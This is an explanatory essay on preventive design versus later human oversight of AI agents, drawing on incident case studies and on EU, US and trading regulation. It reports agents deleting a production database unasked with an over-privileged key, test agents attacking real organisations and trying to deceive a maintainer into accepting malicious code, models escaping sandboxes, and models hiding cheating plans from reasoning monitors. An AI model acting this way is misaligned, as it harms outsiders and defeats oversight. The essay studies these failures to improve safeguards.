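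A safer design can also make people less watchful, because they see fewer real problems. Suppose ten bad payments pass the limits and the clerk misses 20% of them, so two remain. Better limits let only eight through, but she grows less attentive and misses 30%, which leaves 2.4. A large enough improvement avoids this problem. If the limits let only one bad payment through, at most one remains even if she stops checking. The firm should therefore worry most when people overestimate a small improvement.

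The third danger is that training can spoil the evidence a monitor depends on. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor finds a plan to cheat in its written reasoning. The number of alarms may fall because the model cheats less, or because it no longer writes down its plans, and the developer can't tell which from the alarms alone. This is why Anthropic tries not to score its models' private reasoning. When Anthropic added a monitor for escape attempts to its training, it modified the monitor to avoid rewarding models for evading it.

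It is safer for a developer to use a monitor's alarms to find and repair a faulty training task than to score the model on them, but repeated testing still favours models that pass for the wrong reason. Suppose a set of tests catches 90% of misaligned models (those with goals their developer didn't intend) and passes all others. If one training attempt in ten produces a misaligned model, a model that passes has about a 1% chance of being misaligned. If nine attempts in ten do, the chance is about 47%. A developer doesn't know in advance how often its attempts will produce misaligned models, but many failures before the first pass suggest that the rate is high.

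### Which should come first?

Some researchers would put design first because late intervention is unreliable. Manheim and Homewood point out that control in advance may be the only workable choice when a system acts too fast for people to check or when human checks cost too much. Neth adds that even one failure to defer to humans could be catastrophic if its effects are permanent. In an example he borrows from Russell, an AI's plan to stop climate change would turn the sky orange forever, and a confident AI might carry it out without asking.

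The main objection is that designers will make mistakes. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, starts from this in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*. Bumpers at a bowling alley block the gutters, so that even a badly aimed ball reaches the pins. Bowman would give top priority to safeguards that catch a misaligned model and allow its developer to correct course:

1. Train the model with existing methods.
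2. Audit it in several largely independent ways during training, for instance by examining its internal workings and by trying to provoke bad behaviour.
3. If there are warning signs, look for the cause.
4. Go back to an earlier stage of training, change whatever seems responsible, and try again.
5. Release the model once it appears sound, keep monitoring it, and return to step 3 if new warning signs appear.

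Bowman argues that researchers are unlikely to understand alignment well enough in the next few years to predict whether a particular training method will work. He thinks they are more likely to be able to detect serious misalignment before it does irreversible harm. No single audit is reliable enough, but he expects that no model of roughly human-expert ability could evade half a dozen good ones at once.

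Bowman acknowledges that the approach gives up on making highly confident arguments for safety, and that systems far more capable than people might evade the audits in ways nobody anticipated. Repeating the loop also selects for models that can pass the audits while misaligned. He thinks developers with an excellent set of audits might run the loop thousands of times without much damage, but that with only two or three audits and some bad luck, a handful of repetitions could cause failure. Developers also need time to start again, which competition may not allow.

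Both sides accept that people need to design systems carefully and correct them later. They differ on whether a warning will come before irreversible harm. Bowman's strategy is most persuasive for faults like the misread credit notes, which cause small losses that the payment firm can usually recover. It becomes riskier as agents become able to do permanent damage before auditors notice.

Others think no combination of the two would make full autonomy acceptable. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), which Manheim and Homewood cite, Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow as they hand over more control. If developers don't build fully autonomous agents, they don't have to show that late intervention would work on them. But people would lose whatever benefits such agents would bring, and developers would have to agree on where full autonomy begins.

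The payment agent, with its few tools and its clerk, is clearly on the permitted side of that line. But suppose the firm let the agent write its own software, open accounts and change its own limits, and kept the clerk to approve its proposals. If she approved everything without understanding it, the firm could say that a person was still in control, although the agent would be fully autonomous in practice. A ban would therefore need to require that a person be present and specify what they must be able to do.

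## What do real failures show?

Correcting a system after it starts acting works only if a warning comes before the harm is irreversible, and past failures give some idea of how often that happens. For each case, we look at which built-in safeguard was missing or failed, what alerted people, how long the alert took, and what they changed afterwards. Official US investigators examined a 2012 trading loss and a fatal 2018 car crash in detail, but nearly everything publicly known about the 2026 cases comes from the organisations involved.

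### Two accidents with older automation

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its order router malfunctioned. The router, a program that split customers' orders and sent them to exchanges, turned 212 orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million.

According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician installing new software on the router's eight servers missed one. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The code had once counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the part that did the counting and didn't test the remaining code. When the new orders activated the old code, it kept trading after they were complete because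 it no longer counted the shares.

Nobody checked the technician's work, and Knight had no written rule requiring a check. A limit on the firm's total exposure could still have contained the mistake. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but hadn't connected it to the router, so exceeding the limit didn't stop the orders. The payment firm would have the same weakness if its policy document set a cap that the payment software didn't enforce.

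Knight's systems began sending staff automatic emails about the problem at 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30. There were 97 of them, and they identified the router and the error. Staff generally didn't read such emails, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts. After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up on a monitoring screen. The screen didn't show the limits, lagged when trading was heavy, and didn't send automatic alerts.

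Knight's staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code there too. Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Such guidance has to account for how quickly harm builds up. Under OpenAI's rule, which pauses an activity unless staff can dismiss the alarm within 30 minutes, Knight would have lost about $300 million before the pause, at its average rate of loss.

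The SEC fined Knight $12 million and made it hire an independent consultant to review its controls. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC also criticised how the firm had handled earlier incidents. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks had used test data to quote real prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but didn't consider whether others could also send faulty orders, and ten months later faulty orders from another system cost it about 60 times as much.

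In the car crash, the company had itself removed several protections. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

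| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The system detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification changes repeatedly, and each change discards the record of her movement |
| 1.2 | The system predicts a collision and starts a one-second wait |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and begins to slow the car gradually |
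| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

Volvo had equipped the car with automatic emergency braking, but it was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber's software waited a second before any emergency braking, because the company worried about false alarms. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software didn't brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber relied on the operator to handle such emergencies. In the autumn of 2017 it had reduced the crew in each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars.

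The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. A rough calculation supports this. The car was travelling at 44 miles an hour. Given the police estimate of how hard it could brake on that road, a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have stopped in about 3.7 seconds and 51 metres. The pedestrian was 107 metres away when the system first detected her.

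The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, since her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. But it also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about automation complacency. A camera filmed every operator, but managers rarely watched the recordings. In the ten months before the crash, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, so Uber knew the ban alone did not work. The case supports Green's complaint that oversight can shift blame to front-line staff, although here the investigators looked beyond the operator.

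Uber resumed testing nine months later on a one-mile loop, at no more than 25 miles an hour. It put two people in each car, monitored their attention live, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second wait. In Uber's simulation of the crash, its new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. That is weak evidence about other crashes, because the engineers knew what had gone wrong in this one.

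### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database that the company's customers depended on. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when it ran into a problem with login details. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.

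Two safeguards built in beforehand failed. The agent's written instructions prohibited destructive actions unless the user requested them, but the agent took one without being asked. It also found and used an access key that Crane had created for managing web addresses. The key gave it much broader permissions, including the ability to delete production data.

Crane blames Railway, the company that hosted the database, for offering no keys with narrower powers. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that narrower keys existed but admits that the process for creating a key didn't make the choice obvious. Both have an interest in the dispute, since Crane had consulted lawyers and Railway sells hosting to people who use agents. But they agree that this key had more power than its job required, which least privilege is meant to prevent.

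Crane alerted Railway's management within ten minutes, but the deletion had taken nine seconds, too little time for anyone to stop it. When customers deleted data through Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before carrying out the deletion, and they could undo it in that time. The agent instead used Railway's programming interface, which deleted data immediately. If the interface had also waited 48 hours, Crane's alert would have come in time.

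This is unusually good evidence for building in a delay, because the same company offered the same action with and without one. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to every deletion, including those of backups. Crane also wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't give on its own, such as an approval by text message.

The deletion was reversible, though for more than a day Railway couldn't tell Crane whether it was. He restored a three-month-old backup and helped his customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* that the outage lasted over 30 hours and that Crane confirmed the following Monday that the data was back. Railway had kept separate copies for disasters, but its system had made the backups look unavailable. A firm that has never practised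 restoring its data may also not know which of its agent's actions it can undo.

### Tests that reached real people and companies

Several organisations discovered in the summer of 2026 that agents they were testing had acted against outsiders. One was the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *Incident Report* (AISI, 2026) describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer into approving the code.

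AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure what the models could do. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it wasn't clear that models trained to behave well needed this instruction. AISI had considered the risk acceptable for earlier models, and it admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

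Some runs also had a faulty task description, which led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. This doesn't fully explain what happened, because agents overstepped in other runs even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the unsanctioned behaviour had started on 25 July, so it went unnoticed for up to three days. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the exercise as it ran.

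The project's maintainer, who had no part in the test, refused the malicious code. Another member of the public also suspected the code and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm but said that in several cases human vigilance had only narrowly prevented it. The maintainer did much better than most of Anthropic's paid testers, perhaps because maintainers expect some contributions from strangers to be bad.

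AISI now requires a specific reason for giving a test internet access and is building finer controls on what agents can reach. It is also adding checks that each task has a legitimate solution, and live monitoring that can block actions. One agent left accounts and other material online that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. The ten runs therefore don't show that agents overstep 8% of the time, even in this exercise.

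Anthropic found its own incidents only after a competitor disclosed one. On 21 July OpenAI reported that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. The review began on 23 July, and the company stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found three cases in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

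The earliest of the three cases dated from April, so Anthropic took about three months to notice it. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had detected the intrusion. In one case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a harmful software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before the site's own security software removed it.

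In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of records that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and had a model review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Anthropic's precautions had a shared cause of failure, in the sense described for the payment firm. The company had relied mainly on keeping the test environment sealed, and the open connection undermined its other precautions too. It made the models' instructions about internet access false. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that its public models have, a step it considered safe only while the environment was sealed.

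OpenAI's case was different because the models broke out of an isolated environment. Checking the configuration would have prevented Anthropic's incidents but not OpenAI's. This is partly why Anthropic has since moved its riskier internal hacking tests to stronger sandboxes.

### Anthropic's revised explanation

In its first report, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It argued that the models had been wrong about their environment and had reasonably treated real systems as simulated. Anthropic found it somewhat reassuring that the newest of the three models stopped its attack when it identified the target as real.

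By September Anthropic had changed its mind and put more of the blame on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. It reached this view partly by restarting the models at various points in the original runs and changing what they saw:

- Clearer signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
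- Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the earlier context, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.
- Opus 4.7 had known that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.
- The model that had stopped by itself usually continued its attack when Anthropic reran it, so its restraint may have been luck.

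These experiments are better evidence than the models' own statements, because they test whether a model's stated reason affects its behaviour. Anthropic admitted that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from what the models wrote about their beliefs. The same caution applies to the much-quoted "confession" in which the PocketOS agent listed the rules it had broken. The list shows that the agent could state the rules afterwards, but it is little evidence of why the agent broke them.

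The new explanation also changes what has to be fixed. A developer can correct a test environment permanently, but a model's habits carry over into every later task. In a simulated version of such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how to interpret the 30%, because the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Its pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this severe in Mythos 5.

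Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new monitors, which block actions live, reliably caught them. The hacking filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the original incidents, and auto mode would have blocked two. The monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The result for the public filters is the most informative because Anthropic had developed them for ordinary use. It built the live monitors in response to these incidents, so their success should be expected.

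All these accounts come from organisations investigating themselves. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the four incidents. METR can see records from outside the period of the incidents and question staff, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended. AISI also planned a review by METR but was still working out the scope when it published its report.

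### A false tip to the police

Unintended actions also occurred outside hacking tests. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled in a form there, indicating that it might have information about a case. In a separate incident, a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before doing so.

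CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after Claude submitted it. The site had marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. The police still called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and said that such cases involve real victims and grieving families.

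No technical barrier kept the model from submitting forms on live sites. In its October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic said it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This went further than its August changes, which focused on hacking tests and other high-risk work. A developer that monitors only its most dangerous tests may miss an ordinary task that affects the public.

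### How far the evidence goes

Six cases are too few to estimate how often either kind of measure fails, and they are not a random sample. Successful safeguards are also largely missing from the record, which makes both kinds of measure look worse than they are.

Some failures are also missing from the public record. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic might not have looked for them without OpenAI's disclosure. Companies that never search their records won't find incidents to disclose, so a company with many published incidents may simply be more thorough or open than its competitors.

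The tests by AISI and Anthropic also differ from ordinary use. Both organisations told the models to attack something and switched off safeguards, so the results are better evidence about badly contained tests than about the agents most customers use. This objection doesn't apply to PocketOS, whose agent was doing ordinary work for a paying customer.

Hindsight is another problem, because investigators can nearly always name a limit that would have prevented an accident. That doesn't prove the limit would have done more good than harm. Uber's one-second wait looks indefensible after the crash in Tempe, but braking suddenly for hazards that don't exist can also cause accidents. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the wait, though by then it was testing at much lower speeds.

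People often relied on a limit that they had stated but not enforced, a pattern that is still hard to dismiss because it appears in cases with very different technology. Knight had a $2 million limit that couldn't stop an order, Uber had a ban on phones that managers rarely checked, PocketOS had written rules against destructive actions, and Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access. The payment firm should therefore try to exceed its cap with a harmless test payment, since reading the settings would not show whether the cap is enforced.

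The time people took to notice a failure also varied, from seconds to months. It was longest where nobody was watching for that kind.

| Case | Upstream limit that was missing or failed | What alerted people | How long it took | What people changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | No limit on total exposure that could stop orders, and no second check of new software | Emails that nobody acted on, then a monitoring screen | Emails began 89 minutes before the market opened; the faulty trading lasted about 45 minutes | Independent review of software releases, trading limits and incident response |
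| Uber test car, 2018 | Volvo's emergency braking was off, and Uber's own software held back | The operator looked up; the system's alert came later | About 5 seconds after the system first detected the pedestrian | Emergency braking, two operators, live attention monitoring and lower speeds |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | An access key with too much power, and no delay before deletion | The founder raised the alarm | Under ten minutes, but the deletion took nine seconds | A 48-hour delay on all deletions |
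| AISI's tests, July 2026 | Internet access left open on purpose, with no rule against acting on outsiders | General security monitoring | Up to three days, then an hour to contain | Tighter internet access, live monitoring and checks on tasks |
| Anthropic's hacking tests, January to July 2026 | A test environment connected to the internet by mistake | A search of old records after OpenAI's disclosure | About three months for the April incident and seven for the January one | Live blocking, stronger sandboxes and rules for outside testers |
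| False police tip, July 2026 | No barrier to submitting forms on live websites | Anthropic found it and told the police | 81 days until the police knew | No live internet access in internal evaluations |

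## How do laws and standards divide the work?

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires both upstream and downstream measures and divides them between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, and a deployer uses it. The payment agent's vendor would be a provider, and the firm would be a deployer.

Most of these duties apply only to high-risk systems, which are either used for a listed sensitive purpose, such as hiring or credit scoring, or part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Paying suppliers isn't a listed purpose, so the firm's main duty for its payment agent is to support its staff's understanding of AI. A 2026 amendment made clear that the firm needn't guarantee any particular level of understanding. But if the firm buys a second agent from the same vendor to rank job applicants, with a personnel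 officer reviewing the rankings, that agent is high-risk.

### Design first, then people

Article 9, as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, requires the provider to deal with risks in this order:

1. Eliminate or reduce them through design, as far as technically feasible.
2. Where appropriate, add measures to control the risks that design can't eliminate.
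3. Give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

This is close to the safety engineers' hierarchy. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must also be acceptable. The provider has to consider how its measures interact, which in principle includes whether one safeguard could make people careless about another.

Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Oversight is meant especially for risks that remain after the other requirements have been applied. The provider can build the oversight measures into the system, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. This division between companies differs from the one between upstream and downstream measures, since the provider also builds downstream measures such as the stop button.

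The table lists what Article 14 requires an overseer to be able to do, with examples of what each company might contribute for the hiring agent. The Act doesn't go into this much detail.

| The officer must be able to | The vendor could supply | The firm could add |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the agent's limits and notice anomalies | Test results by type of job, alerts for unusual rankings | Training |
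| Stay aware of automation bias | A screen that shows the application before the ranking | A workload that leaves time to disagree |
| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of what a score means | Practice on the firm's own vacancies |
| Disregard, override or reverse a ranking | An override that works | Authority to use it |
| Stop the agent safely | A stop button that loses no applications | Someone on duty who may press it |

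The list covers causal power and knowledge well, two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. It addresses a third, self-control, only by mentioning automation bias, and it leaves out the fourth, intentions. Article 26 fills part of the gap by requiring deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Support could include enough time for each review, but the article doesn't mention workload.

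The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The second check adds less if both people see the same match score first.

Once the hiring agent is running, the firm must monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. If the firm has reason to think that using the agent as instructed could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the agent and inform the vendor and the authorities. The vendor must collect and analyse data on the agent's performance throughout its lifetime (Article 72) and use those data to look for new risks (Article 9).

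Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers normally have up to 15 days after they or the deployer become aware of an incident, but only ten for a death and two for a widespread infringement or such a disruption of critical infrastructure. A near miss doesn't count, so nobody has to report a discriminatory ranking that the officer catches in time. If the agent ranks women lower for a year and nobody notices because nobody compares the results, the 15 days never begin.

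### Later dates and unfinished standards

Few of these duties have practical effect yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the core rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 9, 14 and 26. These rules will apply to systems on the list of sensitive uses from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to systems in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

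The regulation didn't postpone Articles 72 and 73, which are in another chapter, so monitoring and incident reporting formally start before the design rules. But they probably have little to apply to, because the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 either. The Act also exempts systems already on sale by then unless their design changes significantly. A vendor that sells its first hiring agent in November 2027 can keep selling the same version without meeting the new requirements, though replacing the underlying model later may well count as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

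The omnibus removed machines from the Act's direct requirements and instead requires the European Commission to add corresponding ones to the 2023 machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The European Parliament and Council cited late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The Act's requirements are broad, and a harmonised standard turns them into specific steps. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers.

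CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July that the two European standards bodies had published the first standard supporting the Act. According to BSI (2026), Britain's standards body, the standard's structure follows Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists it as applicable since 14 October, following a Commission decision. A well-documented management process is useful, but it doesn't show whether a personnel officer can catch a bad ranking.

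The standards that deal more directly with control are at an earlier stage. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) reached the draft stage in May. DIN, the German standards body, published its draft on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August and took comments until 7 October.

The oversight draft covers several problems that the Act leaves open, including how quickly people have to react, cases where they can't intervene in real time, overload, and testing for automation bias. It distinguishes three kinds of oversight: later review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It also covers the conditions for leaving a measure to the deployer and keeping the people who check biometric matches independent of each other.

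Developing standards faster may make them worse. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure for AI standards in which the bodies skip the final vote if the consultation on a draft is positive, and deal with comments in the next version. If the oversight draft takes this route, a weak test for automation bias could remain in the first edition even after critics point it out. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) is also in draft at the international level, but following such guidance doesn't by itself bring the Act's presumption of compliance.

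### Who answers when the design defeats the overseer?

If the vendor's screen shows the personnel officer a score for each applicant but not the application, she can't judge the ranking. In that case the vendor has failed to meet Article 14, which requires it to supply a system whose output she can interpret and sensibly override, and the firm can't fix this by hiring a better officer.

The firm still has its own duties. If the officer reports after a week that she is guessing, the firm arguably has reason to think the agent endangers applicants' rights, and would have to stop using it. But Article 26 doesn't require the firm to find out whether she can do the job. A firm that never asks her may never learn that it has to act, which gives it some advantage over a firm that does ask.

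Responsibility is harder to assign when a design works at one scale and fails at another. The vendor might have tested the agent with an officer who read 20 full applications a day, while the firm gives its officer 400. The firm has broken the instructions if they set a limit, but otherwise each company can blame the other. Article 9 requires the vendor to consider the context in which customers will presumably use the system, but Article 26 leaves the firm free to organise its own staff. The obvious remedy is for vendors to state the largest workload at which they have shown that oversight works.

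A deployer can also become a provider. If the firm reused its payment agent to rank applicants, Article 25 would make the firm the provider of a high-risk system. The original vendor would normally have to hand over documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a restriction in the vendor's terms could leave the firm responsible for the design of a system it can't inspect.

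The vendor may be in a similar position with the developer of the underlying model. Article 25 requires a written agreement on the information and technical access the vendor needs to meet its obligations. The omnibus allows authorities to impose fines for breaching either of these duties to cooperate. This should help, but a small vendor may have little power to negotiate the terms of the agreement.

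### Does anyone have to measure whether oversight works?

A provider could probably argue plausibly that it complies without measuring how well people oversee its system. Article 14 requires effective oversight but sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Its only requirement on automation bias is that the design enable people to remain aware of it. A provider could point to a warning in the manual, an override button and a training course. Among the systems on the list of sensitive uses, only biometric ones currently involve an outside assessment body, so the provider of a hiring agent would assess its own product.

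Article 9 can be read more strictly. It requires providers to test their systems before sale against metrics and thresholds they set in advance, and to keep the residual risk acceptable, so a provider that relies on oversight to reduce the risk would need some estimate of how much oversight reduces it. Suppose the agent would wrongly reject 100 qualified applicants a year, and the vendor assumes that officers will catch 80 of these errors. If they catch only 14%, as Anthropic's paid testers did with dangerous commands, 86 applicants are wrongly rejected instead of 20, and the vendor's paperwork would not show the difference.

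Logs from real use alone can't settle this, because they don't show how many bad rankings the officer accepted. The firm would also need to plant errors or get an independent review of some rejected applications. Green's proposal for government algorithms would close the gap by requiring evidence that oversight works before an agency relies on it. The draft standard's section on automation bias could close part of it if the final version requires a realistic test with a pass mark.

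Another part of the Act comes closer to requiring results. Since 2 December 2026 it has prohibited AI systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also prohibits systems that could foreseeably and reproducibly make such material if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse. The regulation's preamble gives examples of both kinds of safeguard, including cleaning training data, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. Under the preamble, preventive measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the outcome or make it sufficiently unlikely. These measures are easier to test than oversight of hiring because testers can try to produce a prohibited image.

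### Trading rules put the duties on one firm

Financial regulators dealt with fast automated decisions long before the AI Act. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010 for brokers with direct access to markets, and brought its first case under the rule against Knight Capital. EU Regulation 2017/589 covers investment firms that trade by algorithm.

| | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU Regulation 2017/589 | AI Act, high-risk systems |
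|---|---|---|---|
| Before an action | Controls block orders that exceed credit or capital limits or look erroneous | Separate testing, then limits on the price, value and volume of orders | Design that reduces risk as far as technically feasible |
| During operation | Surveillance staff receive immediate reports of trades | Live monitoring, with alerts within five seconds | People able to monitor, in proportion to the risk |
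| Stopping | Automatic blocking, but no kill function by name | A kill function that cancels any or all unexecuted orders | A stop button or similar procedure |
| Afterwards | Yearly review of effectiveness and certification by the chief executive | Checks on completed trades and a yearly self-assessment | Monitoring after sale and incident reports |
| Who has the duties | The broker | The investment firm, even for software it buys | Provider and deployer, each for its part |

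The last row shows the biggest difference. An investment firm remains fully responsible for software it has bought, so it can't defend itself to its regulator by saying that a vendor's design made monitoring impossible. That gives it a strong reason to reject software it can't control. The same rule would be harsh on a small employer, which has much less technical knowledge and less power over its vendors. The AI Act's division of responsibility is fairer to such customers, but it makes it easier for vendors and customers to blame each other.

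The trading rules can also be more exact because orders have a price and a size, which software can check against a limit before sending the order. Nobody can write a similar numerical limit for an unfair ranking. Even in trading, the kill function cancels only unfilled orders, so completed trades still stand. The limits on each order therefore provide most of the protection when an algorithm is fast.

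The trading rules are a better model for the payment firm than the AI Act, because payments also have amounts and recipients. Neither set of rules binds the firm's agent, but the firm could adopt enforced limits, rapid alerts, a tested stop function and a yearly review that a named director must sign.

### Proposals in the US Congress

The United States has no comparable federal law for advanced AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, none of them law as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

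The proposals differ in what they require before and after release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which might cover break-ins like those during Anthropic's tests. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

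The SAFE AI Act most clearly combines rules set in advance with liability afterwards. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson argued that the two can correct each other's weaknesses. Most of the act's measures would start after 18 months. These proposals focus on the companies that develop models, so they would do less than the AI Act to settle what a business owes when it puts an employee in charge of an agent.

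### Autonomous weapons

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For weapons, a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already divides some of the work. States that have joined must check whether a new weapon would be lawful before adopting it, and those who plan or decide on an attack must take precautions to spare civilians. These duties fall on states and their forces, not on the companies that design the weapons.

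States have discussed more specific rules under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for years. Drafts from its expert group combine limits on a weapon's targets and on the duration, area and scale of its operation with human judgement and control suited to the circumstances of use. If nobody can recall a weapon, human control over it would depend almost entirely on those limits.

The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Travers had written in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (2026) that states would deliberate there on a possible basis for a future instrument. Ziegler reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) that the convention's 128 member states couldn't agree on a specific mandate for a binding ban. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition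 from the United States and Russia.

Løvold (2026) explains in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. States decided instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding. The convention's decisions need consensus, so a single government can hold up the next step too. Meanwhile, within existing law, each state decides how tightly to limit a weapon before launch and whether anyone must be able to stop it afterwards.
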